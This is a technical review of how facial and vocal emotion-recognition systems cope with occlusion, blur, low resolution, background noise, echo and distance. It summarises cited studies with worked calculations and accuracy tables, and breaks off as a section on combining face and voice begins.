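Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describe a four-emotion classifier for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They expanded 23,630 images to about 260,000 using rotation, darkness, high contrast, noise, blur and simulated head coverings. The classifier's overall accuracy was 68.2%. Its accuracy stayed above 66% on every kind of damage except blur, where it was 54.9%.

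Autischer and colleagues also enlarged the network, added a dataset and changed the loss function, so these figures do not show how much the damaged copies contributed to the improvement over the older model (53.9%), or whether they reduced accuracy on clean images. The coverings imitate hijabs, caps and strands of hair, which leave the mouth visible, so the result above 66% on those images does not show how well the model handles surgical masks.

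Blur remained the weak point even though the training included it, because training cannot restore the information that blur removes. If the training images are so blurred that nobody could tell fear from surprise, training on the "fear" label teaches the network to guess. A sensible limit is the highest severity at which annotators still agree on most of the faces. I would still start with this method, since it adds nothing to the running time and gives a fair baseline for more elaborate designs.

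### Giving covered regions less influence

An older approach, used in *Confidence-Weighted Local Expression Predictions for Occlusion Handling in Expression Recognition* (2016), classifies each region of the face separately and averages the predictions, weighted by confidence. Suppose happiness gets a probability of 0.7 from the eye region and 0.1 from a mouth covered by a hand. The plain average is 0.4, but with a confidence of 0.9 for the eyes and 0.1 for the mouth, the weighted average is 0.64.

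Newer networks learn this weighting internally. *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one such network, ORSANet. We can follow how it works from input to output using an image of a surprised man with his hand over his mouth.

1. Three networks process his picture. One extracts general image features. The second, a segmentation network, labels each pixel with the part of the face it shows, and ideally does not label the hand as a mouth. The third produces landmark features. The last two come ready-made and stay fixed during training.
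2. The network normalises the image features F and adjusts them at every position, F′ = γ × norm(F) + β. It computes γ and β from the segmentation map, so it can learn to shrink the features where the hand is. It does this twice, first coarsely and then in more detail.
3. The landmark features then steer the network towards useful positions through attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Here Q comes from the landmarks, K and V come from the adjusted image features, and d is a scaling factor. If a landmark has a similarity score of 2 with the raised brow and 0 with the hand, and these were the only two positions, the brow would get 88% of the weight.
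4. The network adds the result to the image features, mixes in the landmark features once more and repeats the process at several scales. A final layer turns the output into a score for each emotion.

Training also uses a loss that separates the correct emotion from its closest rival. If the correct emotion, surprise, scores 2.0 with a probability of 0.5 and fear scores 1.5, the loss multiplies fear's score by 1 + 0.5, giving 2.25. That raises the penalty from 0.47 to 0.83 and pushes the two emotions further apart. When the rival's score is negative, the loss has the opposite effect, because multiplying the score makes it more negative. Removing this loss lowered performance on covered faces by only 0.3 points.

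Zhai and colleagues tested ORSANet on RAF-DB with artificial masks over 10% to 30% of the image, on the RAF-DB test images with real coverings, and on Occlu-FER, their own collection of covered faces.

| Accuracy | RAF-DB | 10% masked | 30% masked | RAF-DB, real coverings | Occlu-FER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSANet | 92.3% | 90.5% | 84.0% | 87.8% | 68.1% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 86.8% | 66.8% |
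| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 89.5% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 66.1% |
| CLIPER | 91.6% | 88.6% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 67.6% |
| EfficientFace | 88.4% | 87.9% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 66.0% |

ORSANet has the highest accuracy throughout, with no loss on the full test set. But its margins are small, and on Occlu-FER it beats CLIPER by only four images out of 880. In Zhai and colleagues' own results, ORSANet loses 8.3 points at 30% masking and EfficientFace loses 7.4, which contradicts their claim that ORSANet declines least as the masked area grows.

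The segmentation map seems to help. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the whole RAF-DB test set and by 2.3 points on the covered faces. But the map also adds computation that ORSANet's published figure doesn't count, because that figure leaves out the two fixed networks that have to run on every image.

A more transparent method, for builders who work with action units, is to discard the units that the camera could not have recorded. *OccFace* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a landmark detector that also predicts whether each of its 100 points is visible. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), the software checks whether the skin around the relevant landmarks is visible and runs a separate hand detector, because a hand has the same colour as a face. It discards every action unit in a frame if the head turns more than 30 degrees to either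 side or if its vertical angle is outside −30 to 15 degrees.

That system replaces the discarded values with zero, which is also the value for a face that isn't moving. If someone smiles at intensity 3 for 60 frames but covers their mouth for half of them, the average is 1.5. Marking the covered frames as missing and averaging only the rest would keep it at 3.

### Restoring the face first

Restoration software tries to rebuild a sharp face before the classifier processes it. STAR-FER restores only part of the face. A small network examines the blurry picture and its degree of reduction, ranks the pixels by how much restoring them should help, and decides what share to restore, between 5% and 35%. The restorer produces a sharper version S of the blurry image L, and the software combines them as

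X = L + M × (S − L),

where M is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. ResNet-18 then classifies X.

On RAF-DB faces with resolution reduced by factors of 2 to 8, STAR-FER averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for ResNet-18 alone. SR-FER, which restores the whole image, averaged 79.9%. FSR-FER, which restores features instead of pixels, averaged 77.0%, worse than ResNet-18 with no restoration. Wu, Gan and colleagues did not test full-resolution faces, so it is unknown whether these methods lower accuracy on clean images.

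The gain depends heavily on severity. On FERPlus, STAR-FER added at most about half a point for reductions up to 5 times, but 1.9 points at 6 times and 7.4 at 8 times. Choosing the pixels individually made little difference. Always restoring the eyes and mouth gave 80.4% on RAF-DB, half a point below the full method, and did slightly better than the full method for reductions of 2 and 3 times.

On a small computer of the kind used in robots, ResNet-18 took 15 milliseconds per face and STAR-FER took 85. (A version that skips calculations for unselected pixels took 123, because the bookkeeping took more time than skipping the calculations saved.) Running restoration only on very small faces would avoid most of the added delay.

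### Can restoration invent an expression?

Many different sharp faces can look the same in a small, blurry image, so restoration software has to choose among them. Rizvi, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AffectSRNet*, argue that ordinary methods distort expressions when they enlarge a face. Some programs search an image generator's possible outputs for a face that matches the blurry one, and *Kalman-Inspired Feature Propagation for Video Face Super-Resolution* (2024) notes that the results are not very faithful to the original. A generator trained mostly on smiling portraits could easily turn an unclear mouth into a smile.

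AffectSRNet uses facial landmarks to preserve the shape of the expression during restoration, but it has to find them in the low-resolution image, where they are least reliable. Rizvi and colleagues' check for preserved emotion is also weaker than it sounds. One measure compares the distribution of a classifier's scores before and after restoration, and another compares the classifier's average confidence.

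Suppose a test set has 100 happy and 100 sad faces, and the classifier assigns 90% probability to the correct emotion for each face. A restorer then makes every happy face look sad and every sad face look happy, and the classifier assigns 90% to the wrong emotion each time. The distribution of predicted emotions and the confidence are unchanged, so the restorer would score as perfect on both measures even though every prediction is now wrong.

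A better check compares the classifier's answers for each face before and after restoration. It counts the answers that restoration corrected, the answers it made wrong, and the neutral faces that gained an expression. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the first two counts. STAR-FER's net gain of about two points could mean that restoration corrected 2 faces per hundred and made none wrong, or that it corrected 12 and made 10 wrong.

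STAR-FER's training strengthens the objection, because the restorer learns partly from the classifier's errors and so is rewarded for any change that leads to the right label. This helps accuracy, but it may also make unusual expressions look more like textbook ones, which would be a particular problem with spontaneous faces. Restoring only part of the face offers little protection if that part includes the mouth.

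A cautious option is to use the restored picture only to find and align the face, and to classify the original pixels. *Visual Style Prompt Learning Using Diffusion Models for Blind Face Restoration* (2024) reports that restoration raised a landmark detector's success rate to 100% and cut its error by 3.65%. The classifier would then get a better-aligned face without any invented detail, although a 3.65% reduction is unlikely to improve its accuracy much.

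### Turned heads and poor video frames

The usual way to make features tolerate head rotation is to train on faces seen from many angles. Hu and colleagues attribute OpenFace 3.0's robustness to training on varied angles, light and resolution. Landmarks also help, because their positions depend on how far the head has turned and the network can learn to allow for this, although no feature can recover a lip corner that has turned out of view. JÂA-Net, an action-unit detector, learns to find landmarks and action units together and uses the landmarks to choose which areas to examine. *JÂA-Net* (2020) reports that when half of each BP4D face was covered, the detector's results depended less on which half was covered than those of two earlier detectors.

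Video offers a second chance, since a hand moves away and a head turns back. Saito, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture*, added a step to their video method specifically for brief coverings and large head turns. A simpler design weights each frame by its quality,

p = Σ qₜpₜ / Σ qₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of an emotion in frame t and qₜ is the frame's quality. Suppose a two-second clip has 15 sharp frames with a happiness probability of 0.9 and 45 blurry frames with 0.2. The plain average is 0.38. With a quality of 0.9 for the sharp frames and 0.2 for the blurry ones, the weighted average is 0.62.

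Weighting frames by sharpness may favour the calm moments before and after a strong expression, because people move when they feel something. A startled person jerks her head back and a laughing person rocks forward, so the frames with the strongest expression may also be the blurriest.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) instead tried picking the most expressive frame from spontaneous videos of children. This did not help, because the face was most distorted when the child was speaking or moving rather than holding an expression. Five image models got between 30% and 42% of the clips right, compared with 34% for always answering "happy". A network that models the order of the frames might do better than any rule for choosing frames.

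### Why gains on artificial damage may not carry over

Damaged images usually have several kinds of damage at once. In a dim shop, the camera lengthens its exposure, which blurs anyone walking past. It also amplifies the signal, which adds noise, and then compresses the image. A classifier that handles each of these separately may still fail on the combination. Zhai and colleagues show that ORSANet's segmentation network makes mistakes on low-quality images, so it may not help with a covered mouth when the image is also blurry.

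Benchmark tests also tend to skip the first step, face detection. Wu, Gan and colleagues classified all 3,068 RAF-DB test faces at every resolution, down to one eighth, but in a real system the detector would have missed some of them. They trained and tested the network on the same range of reductions, and the "unseen" levels they tried, such as 4.55 times, lay between levels used in training. The results are good evidence that the network can handle faces at different distances from one kind of camera, but weak evidence that it can handle other image damage.

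Methods can rank differently on artificial and real occlusion. With 30% of the image artificially masked, POSTER beats CLIPER by 0.8 points. On Occlu-FER, where the occlusion is real, CLIPER leads by the same amount, perhaps because it can use the gestures and surroundings in those pictures. Unlike a grey rectangle, a hand over the mouth can also be part of the reaction, as when someone gasps at bad news.

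Difficult faces suffer more from the same damage. At noise level 20, APViT loses 4 points on RAF-DB but 12 on the film stills of SFEW, where it starts from only 57%. Spontaneous expressions are often fainter than acted ones, so they may well lose more still. (The labels on poor images are also less certain, which blurs the measurement itself.)

Extended DISFA has both posed and spontaneous clips, so a builder could use it to test whether image damage lowers accuracy more on spontaneous faces. The builder could apply identical blur, noise and masks to both sets, first one at a time and then together, starting from the full frame so that the test includes face detection failures. If accuracy falls further on the spontaneous clips, posed benchmarks underestimate the effect of damage on spontaneous footage. If the classifier already fails on the undamaged spontaneous clips, a sharper camera will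 not fix those errors.

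## Handling background noise, echo and distance in voice recordings

Background noise, such as a passing bus, mixes with the whole voice, whereas a hand over the mouth hides only part of a face. A classifier may mistake the added sound for emotion. For people, noise rarely removes every cue. In *Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings* (2025), Italian and Dutch listeners became less accurate as noise rose, but they could still make out emotions, especially from prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech.

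### What each kind of damage does

The table shows how each kind of damage affects the main acoustic features. These effects follow from how software computes the features, not from a single experiment.

| Damage | Pitch | Energy | Spectrum | Voice quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | Software misses quiet voiced sounds | Pauses fill up and the range shrinks | Noise fills the gaps between harmonics | The voice seems breathier or rougher |
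| Other people's speech | Software may follow the wrong speaker | Rises when anybody talks | Two voices mix | The values describe neither speaker |
| Echo | Old syllables overlap new ones and blur quick changes | Syllables die away slowly | Each sound smears into the next | Harmonics look less regular |
| Distance | Noise and echo cause more errors | Loudness no longer shows vocal effort | Echo makes up more of the sound | Noise and echo hide fine detail |
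| Cheap microphone | Usually survives | Automatic volume control evens out loud and quiet speech | Low and high frequencies are weak | Distortion of loud speech resembles harshness |
| Telephone or codec | The lowest harmonic may be missing, but the others still reveal the pitch | Mostly survives | A traditional line carries nothing above about 3.4 kHz | Compression discards small irregularities |

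Suppose a woman in a café with 65 dB of background noise speaks at 60 dB when calm and 70 dB when angry. The power of the noise adds to the power of her voice, so the microphone picks up about 66 dB and 71 dB. The difference between her calm and angry speech shrinks from 10 dB to about 5 dB, and her calm speech measures about 6 dB louder than it would in a quiet room. A classifier trained on quiet recordings could easily overestimate her arousal.

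Distance makes this worse. In the open, a voice gets about 6 dB quieter each time the distance doubles, so moving the microphone from 25 centimetres to 2 metres away lowers the voice by about 18 dB, while the background noise stays equally loud. Indoors, reflections from the walls restore some of the lost loudness, but they arrive late and blur the speech.

### Mixing noise at a chosen level

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the speech with that of the noise:

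SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise).

At 0 dB the two are equal, and at MSP-Podcast's 15 dB limit the speech is about 32 times as powerful. To mix noise n into speech s at a chosen SNR, software computes

x = s + g × n, with g = √(P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10))).

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and a recording of bus noise has a power of 0.0025. For an SNR of 5 dB, the gain g is √(0.01 / (0.0025 × 3.16)), or about 1.12, so the software multiplies every noise sample by 1.12 and adds the result to the speech. The gain would be 3.56 for −5 dB and 0.36 for 15 dB.

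Pauses lower a clip's average speech power. If half of a clip is silence, the speech is twice as powerful as that average while the person is talking, so a mix set to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB is actually at 3 dB during the words. Anyone comparing two noise tests should check whether both measured speech power the same way.

### Posed speech with artificial noise

The simplest noise test uses software to add noise to actors' recordings. Limonova and Carignan did this in *Activation vs. valence in noise* with four emotions from RAVDESS (angry, happy, sad and calm). They trained a classifier on 92 acoustic features and tested it on new speakers in white noise, a steady hiss. Accuracy fell from 75% on clean speech to 48% at 20 dB, 43% at 5 dB and 25% at −10 dB, the same as guessing among four equally common emotions.

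Most of the loss in accuracy occurred while the noise was still quiet. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and a listener would have little trouble with it. The emotional cues were probably still in the recording, but the features had moved outside the range in the classifier's training data.

Under noise, the classifier still separated the high-arousal emotions (angry and happy) from the low-arousal ones (sad and calm), but it could no longer distinguish the positive emotion from the negative one within each pair. Four of its five most used features measured energy. Limonova and Carignan recommend features that they expect to resist noise better, such as the long-term tilt of the spectrum, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, breathiness, and pitch contours normalised for each speaker. They did not test a classifier built on these features.

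*Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee, 2025) reports much higher scores. Their network combines wav2vec 2.0 with a small convolutional branch that processes energy, spectral features and the rate at which the waveform crosses zero. They used four posed corpora, including RAVDESS, and trained on noisy and pitch-shifted copies of the recordings. At the highest noise setting, accuracy was lowest with background voices, at 85.4% with children playing and 82.8% in a crowded fish market, compared with 93.2% in white noise and 93.9% with a railway engine.

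Chakrabarty and colleagues set the noise level by peak amplitude rather than signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), scaling the noise so that its loudest instant reached 25%, 50% or 75% of the loudest instant of the speech. Suppose the speech peaks at 1.0 and has a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1. At the 75% setting, steady noise with an RMS level a quarter of its peak would give an SNR of about −5 dB. A recording with one slammed door, whose RMS level might be a twentieth of its peak, would give about +9 dB. The ranking of noises therefore doesn't separate how harmful each one is from how loud it was.

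The scores on clean recordings are another reason for caution. The network scored 99.8% on TESS, in which two women say "Say the word" followed by one of 200 words. That is very weak evidence of how well it would recognize emotion in strangers who choose their own words. Anyone who trains on noisy copies of recordings should split the originals into training and test sets before making the copies.

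### Spontaneous speech, with added noise and in real rooms

The two re-recorded versions of MSP-Podcast allow a fairer test because the speakers were not acting for emotion researchers and the clips keep their original labels.

In *Selective Acoustic Feature Enhancement for Speech Emotion Recognition with Noisy Speech*, Leem, Fulford and colleagues (2023) played each clip alongside old radio shows, which contain voices, music and sound effects, and recorded the mixture on a smartphone. They moved the devices until the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly 10, 5 or 0 dB.

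In *Speech emotion recognition in real static and dynamic human-robot interaction scenarios*, Grágeda, Busso and colleagues (2024) replayed more than 32 hours of clips to a robot in a meeting room. The speech came from 2 metres away, between two loudspeakers playing noise. The robot stood still in one version, and in the other it rolled a metre forwards and backwards while turning its head up to 50 degrees each way.

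A third test, in *Describe Where You Are* (Leem, Fulford and colleagues, 2024), also used podcast speech. It used software to mix in noise recorded in places such as trams and schools. The table gives the CCC for models trained only on clean podcasts. The two clean scores come from Grágeda and colleagues.

| Model and recordings | SNR | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, original podcasts | | 0.61 | 0.52 |
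| wav2vec 2.0, noise added by software | 5 dB | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| | 0 dB | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| | −5 dB | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| wav2vec 2.0, replayed to a still robot | 5.5 dB | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Acoustic features, original podcasts | | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Acoustic features, replayed with radio noise | 10 dB | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| | 5 dB | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | 0 dB | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Acoustic features, replayed to a still robot | 5.5 dB | 0.17 | 0.04 |

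With noise added at an SNR of 5 dB, wav2vec 2.0 predicted arousal almost as well as on clean speech. In the meeting room, at nearly the same SNR, it lost more than a quarter of its score. The two tests used different noise and different releases of the corpus, but echo and distance probably explain much of the difference, because SNR doesn't measure either. A builder who tests only with added noise will therefore overestimate how well the classifier works in a real room.

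In the meeting room, wav2vec 2.0's CCC fell by 51% for valence and 29% for arousal, averaged over the still and the moving robot. Grágeda and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the model's reliance on words to predict valence, since echo and noise make words harder to recognise.

This pattern did not hold in Leem and colleagues' test with added noise, where a WavLM model's scores fell from 0.53 to 0.11 for arousal and from 0.45 to 0.12 for valence as the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 5 to −5 dB.

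Surprisingly, the moving robot did no worse than the still one. Its movement cycle took 7 to 9 seconds and the average clip lasted 5.5 seconds, so good and bad moments probably averaged out within a clip.

People raise their voices in a noisy room, and they may also raise their pitch. A podcast guest who spoke in a quiet studio did neither, so replaying the recording adds real acoustics but not these changes in the voice.

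### The Oval Office tapes

*WHiSER* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem because the noise was there when the people spoke. It uses conversations that President Nixon recorded between 1971 and 1973, mostly with distant microphones. At least five students labeled each of the 5,427 clips, which total about six hours, and 64% of the clips came out as neutral.

Even this corpus leaves out the worst recordings, because Naini and colleagues removed clips with an estimated SNR below 5 dB and then manually removed any they could not understand. They also used models trained on MSP-Podcast to select the emotional clips, which risks the same selection bias as MSP-Podcast.

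The table shows results for wav2vec 2.0. In the middle rows, the model also trained on WHiSER recordings without their labels, using either the adversarial training described earlier or a ladder network, which learns to reconstruct its own internal features from copies with added random noise.

| Training | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) | Four emotions (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts only | 0.301 | 0.395 | 0.592 |
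| Adversarial adaptation | 0.391 | 0.457 | 0.601 |
| Ladder network | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.609 |
| Labelled WHiSER clips | 0.412 | 0.493 | 0.652 |

Arousal is the harder dimension to predict here, whereas in the meeting room it was the easier one. One possible reason is that the speakers sat at different distances from the microphones, so loudness was a poor indicator of vocal effort. The ratings also cluster around the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict.

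Adversarial adaptation closed about 80% of the gap to labelled training for arousal, but only 15% for the four emotions. Unlabelled recordings from the target room are easy to collect, so adaptation is worth trying for a product that reports arousal. But even training on labelled clips from the same tapes gave a score of only 0.41 for arousal, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the recordings or labels themselves, not just from the move from podcasts.

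### Cleaning the sound before classifying it

One possible remedy is speech enhancement, which processes a recording before it reaches the classifier. A network trained on pairs of clean and noisy recordings learns to make the noisy version sound closer to the clean one. In their 2023 study, Leem and colleagues tested two enhancers, MetricGAN and DCCRN, on the smartphone recordings. MetricGAN learns to raise standard scores for sound quality and intelligibility, as predicted by a second network. DCCRN learns to reproduce the clean signal.

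The table also includes three methods that work on acoustic features instead of the sound. All the classifiers trained on clean speech.

| CCC | Arousal, 10 dB | Valence, 10 dB | Arousal, 0 dB | Valence, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 0.278 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.058 |
| DCCRN | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| MetricGAN | 0.342 | 0.110 | 0.168 | 0.073 |
| Robust features only | 0.364 | 0.159 | 0.268 | 0.117 |
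| All features enhanced | 0.450 | 0.179 | 0.393 | 0.147 |
| Only fragile features enhanced | 0.530 | 0.185 | 0.397 | 0.151 |

Sound quality is a poor guide to whether emotional cues have survived. At 10 dB, DCCRN gave the highest sound quality score (PESQ), 2.71 against 2.59 for MetricGAN and 2.49 for the untouched recording, but it almost halved the CCC for arousal.

DCCRN's training objective may explain part of this. It ignores the scale of the output, so an enhancer is not penalized for returning a shout at half its amplitude, or 6 dB quieter. Listeners can correct this by turning up the volume, but it can lead a classifier that uses energy to estimate arousal to rate the voice as calmer. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an earlier system whose enhancer similarly weakened the signal and made arousal and dominance harder to predict. Enhancers may also remove breathiness and harshness,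 since these resemble noise and the words are clear without them.

MetricGAN seems to have had the opposite problem. The features computed from its output had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the noisy recording, so the classifier's input had hardly changed.

Enhancers also depend on being trained on similar noise. When Leem and colleagues trained one on a general noise collection instead of their own recordings, the quality score was 1.74, below the 2.17 that the 0 dB recordings scored before enhancement.

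One response is to train the enhancer and the classifier together, so that training directly penalises the loss of emotional cues. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) takes this approach with MSP-Podcast. It trains with overlapping voices at 5 dB and tests from −5 to 10 dB, including with unfamiliar noise. The experiments leave out room echo to isolate the effect of noise, so they cannot show whether joint training helps when the speaker is far from the microphone.

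### Enhancing only the fragile features

The last row of the table is based on the idea in *Not All Features Are Equal* (Leem, Fulford and colleagues, 2022) that some acoustic features are much more sensitive to noise than others. The 2023 method has four steps.

1. Train 65 small models on clean speech, each with a single feature, such as energy or one band of the spectrum.
2. Test each model on clean and noisy copies of the same labelled clips, and rank the features by how much the score drops. (For valence, ranking by the score in noise worked better.)
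3. Train a network to turn the noisy values of the features into the clean ones.
4. Replace only the low-ranked features with their enhanced values, leave the rest alone, and give all 65 to the emotion model.

At 10 dB, 60 of the 65 models that used a single feature predicted valence at least as well as the model that used all the features, because fragile features made the full model's predictions worse.

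The best selective enhancement setting for arousal still enhanced 90% of the features and left only six or seven untouched. Leaving those few unenhanced raised the CCC from 0.450 to 0.530 at 10 dB, but by only 0.004 at 0 dB, which makes no practical difference.

These tests partly support the features that Limonova and Carignan recommend. The harmonics-to-noise ratio was among the ten best single features for valence on the noisy test clips, but jitter and shimmer, two measures of irregularity in the voice, were among the ten worst for arousal. Despite its poor reputation, energy was the second-best feature for arousal on the noisy development clips, although it dropped out of the top ten on the test clips. Leem and colleagues had normalised each feature over the noisy recordings, and builders should probably try the same with energy before discarding it.

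The exact noise level used in training mattered less than one might expect. On the 0 dB recordings, an enhancer trained at 10 dB gave a CCC of 0.422 for arousal, slightly better than one trained at 0 dB (0.397), though it did worse on valence. The type of noise and the recording set-up were the same throughout, so this does not show that the method would work in new places.

A pretrained speech model is still the better base for a new system. With added noise at 5 dB, wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.40 for valence without enhancement, more than twice the best valence score in the table.

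### Training with added noise and a description of the place

As with face images, developers can train the classifier on damaged copies of the recordings instead of repairing the input. In *Describe Where You Are*, Leem and colleagues trained with noise from 20 kinds of place, such as restaurants, buses and building sites, at signal-to-noise ratios of 2.5, 7.5 or 12.5 dB. They tested on noise from six other kinds of place: plaza, garden, school, tram, sea and boat.

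Researchers have also tried giving the emotion recognition model a sentence about the surroundings, such as "This speech is recorded in tram". RoBERTa, a language model, turns the sentence into a list of numbers. A trained layer resizes the list to match the emotion model's features for one moment of speech, and the software adds it to the sequence as one more moment. Later layers can then use it when processing the speech, and may learn, for example, to give less weight to low rumbling when the sentence mentions a vehicle.

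The table gives the CCC for arousal and then valence, from the paper's July 2024 version.

| Training | wav2vec 2.0, 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | WavLM, 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 0.59, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| Added noise | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.34 | 0.19, 0.13 |
| Added noise, adversarial | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.16 | 0.59, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.22, 0.21 |
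| Added noise and description | 0.63, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.29, 0.23 |

Noise training alone mainly improved valence predictions for wav2vec 2.0 and arousal predictions for WavLM. Adding the description improved results further in nearly every case, most of all for WavLM at −5 dB. Even there, the best CCC was only 0.29, which is too low to rely on for a single clip.

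It is less clear that the model needs a written description of the surroundings. Leem and colleagues also tried a network that derives its description from the recording, so no one has to specify where the speaker is. With WavLM, it scored 0.56 for arousal and 0.43 for valence at 0 dB, slightly better than with the written description, which did better only at −5 dB. A simple further check would be to give the model false descriptions, such as "beach" for a recording made on a tram. If these work as well as the correct ones, the gain comes from something other than information about the place.

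### Simulating the room

Added noise does not prepare a classifier for echo. For that, a builder needs the room's impulse response h, which records how a single click reaches the microphone, first directly and then off the walls. Software simulates the room by applying this response to the clean speech:

x(t) = Σ h(τ) s(t − τ) + g × n(t).

If h contains the direct sound at full amplitude and one reflection at half amplitude 100 milliseconds later, the recording repeats every syllable at half amplitude, starting 100 milliseconds after the original.

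Grágeda and colleagues measured the meeting room's acoustic responses at three robot positions and 21 head angles, and used them to process the training clips. They also combined the signals from the robot's four microphones in two ways. The first, delay-and-sum, lines up the channels before adding them. If the speaker is 30 degrees to one side and two microphones are 20 centimetres apart, the voice travels 10 centimetres further to one of them and arrives 0.29 milliseconds later. Delaying the other channel by that amount makes the voice add up, while sound from other directions partly cancels. The second, MVDR, also estimates the noise and suppresses the directions it comes from.

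| wav2vec 2.0, still robot | SNR | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No combination | 5.5 dB | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Delay-and-sum | 8.3 dB | 0.471 | 0.313 |
| MVDR | 9.4 dB | 0.424 | 0.268 |
| Delay-and-sum, trained on the simulated room | 8.3 dB | 0.556 | 0.320 |
| MVDR, trained on the simulated room | 9.4 dB | 0.546 | 0.258 |

MVDR produced the higher SNR but the lower scores, perhaps because it distorts the voice. As with DCCRN, improving the signal did not improve emotion recognition.

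Training on audio from the simulated room brought the arousal score to within 0.05 of its value on the original podcasts. The valence score recovered much less, reaching 0.320 compared with 0.518 on the original podcasts. If the model predicts valence mainly from words, training it on echo cannot recover words that the echo has made unintelligible.

### Features from a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser has to identify the words in a noisy recording, so its internal features may be less sensitive to noise than those of other models. Shi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of ASR Representations in Real-world Noisy Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested this with Whisper, a recogniser trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. They kept Whisper unchanged and trained small networks to combine the features from all its layers and classify the speech as one of four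 emotions.

They mainly used the acted dialogues in IEMOCAP and added sound from a busy city park or from people talking in an office. The table gives macro recall.

| Model | Clean | Park, 0 dB | Park, −5 dB | People, 0 dB | People, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 65.0% | 61.9% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 50.3% |
| HuBERT | 66.5% | 61.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 54.6% |
| WavLM | 65.3% | 60.3% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
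| Whisper | 76.5% | 73.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.1% |

Whisper scores highest in every column, but it is no more robust than the other models to background voices. It already led by 10 points on clean speech, and adding voices at 0 dB lowered its score by 7.7 points, the largest drop of any model.

Background voices are especially hard for a speech recogniser because it learns to ignore only sounds other than speech. Whisper's word errors, as a share of the words spoken, rose from 28% on clean recordings to 39% with park noise and 57% with background voices, both at 0 dB. With voices at −5 dB, the error rate reached 86%, but the emotion classifier that used Whisper's features still had a macro recall of 63%, so the features must contain more than the words. With voices at 0 dB, a text classifier that used Whisper's transcripts had a macro recall of only 57%, compared with 69% for the classifier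 that used the features.

The comparison favours Whisper in one way, because the versions of the other three models tested were trained on only 960 hours of audiobooks. But a smaller recogniser trained on the same audiobooks also beat those three on IEMOCAP, with 72.8% on clean speech and 66.2% with background voices, so training to transcribe seems to help by itself. On MELD, which uses scenes from the television series *Friends* with their original background sounds, the smaller recogniser did worse than wav2vec 2.0, and Whisper still scored highest, with 49%.

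All of this speech is acted. On IEMOCAP, the training and test clips also appear to share the same noise recordings, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a classifier handles noise that was not in its training data. Testing a classifier that uses Whisper's features on the meeting-room recordings of MSP-Podcast would show how well it handles both spontaneous speech and new noise.

### What each design needs to know and what it costs

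| Design | What the builder needs in advance | Cost on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the sound | Pairs of clean and noisy speech, with noise like that in use | Not measured; software could skip the step in quiet |
| Enhancing fragile features | The same pairs, and noisy copies of labelled clips from each kind of place | Not measured; software could skip the step in quiet |
| Training with added noise | Varied noise, but not the exact place or level | Not measured |
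| Describing the place | Varied noise, and the kind of place each time the classifier runs | Not measured |
| Simulating the room | Impulse responses and, to combine microphones, the speaker's direction | Not measured |
| Recogniser features | Nothing for the recogniser itself; the tested classifiers trained on the test noise | None visible; Whisper also led on clean speech |

The gaps in the last column matter because any training that changes the features can make the classifier worse in quiet rooms. Adversarial noise training probably does, since Leem and colleagues found that it moved the model's features furthest from the original model's features for clean speech. Testing the same model on clean and noisy recordings would show whether it does. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) runs this test on a large set of models, using macro recall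 on the original and noisy versions of the MSP-Podcast test clips.

A builder can use scores on clean and noisy speech to decide whether to adopt a new design. If the design lowers the score by a on clean speech and raises it by b on noisy speech, it helps overall when the share of noisy recordings exceeds a / (a + b). With a loss of 0.02 and a gain of 0.05, that share is about 29%. A call centre where most people phone from quiet homes might do better with the original model, while a robot in a busy lobby would almost certainly benefit from the new design.

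## Combining face, voice and words when one of them is damaged

When different causes damage the image and the sound, a classifier that uses both can often make up for what it loses in one. For example, a robot in a busy lobby usually has a camera as well as microphones, so it can still use people's faces when the room is noisy and their voices when it is dark.

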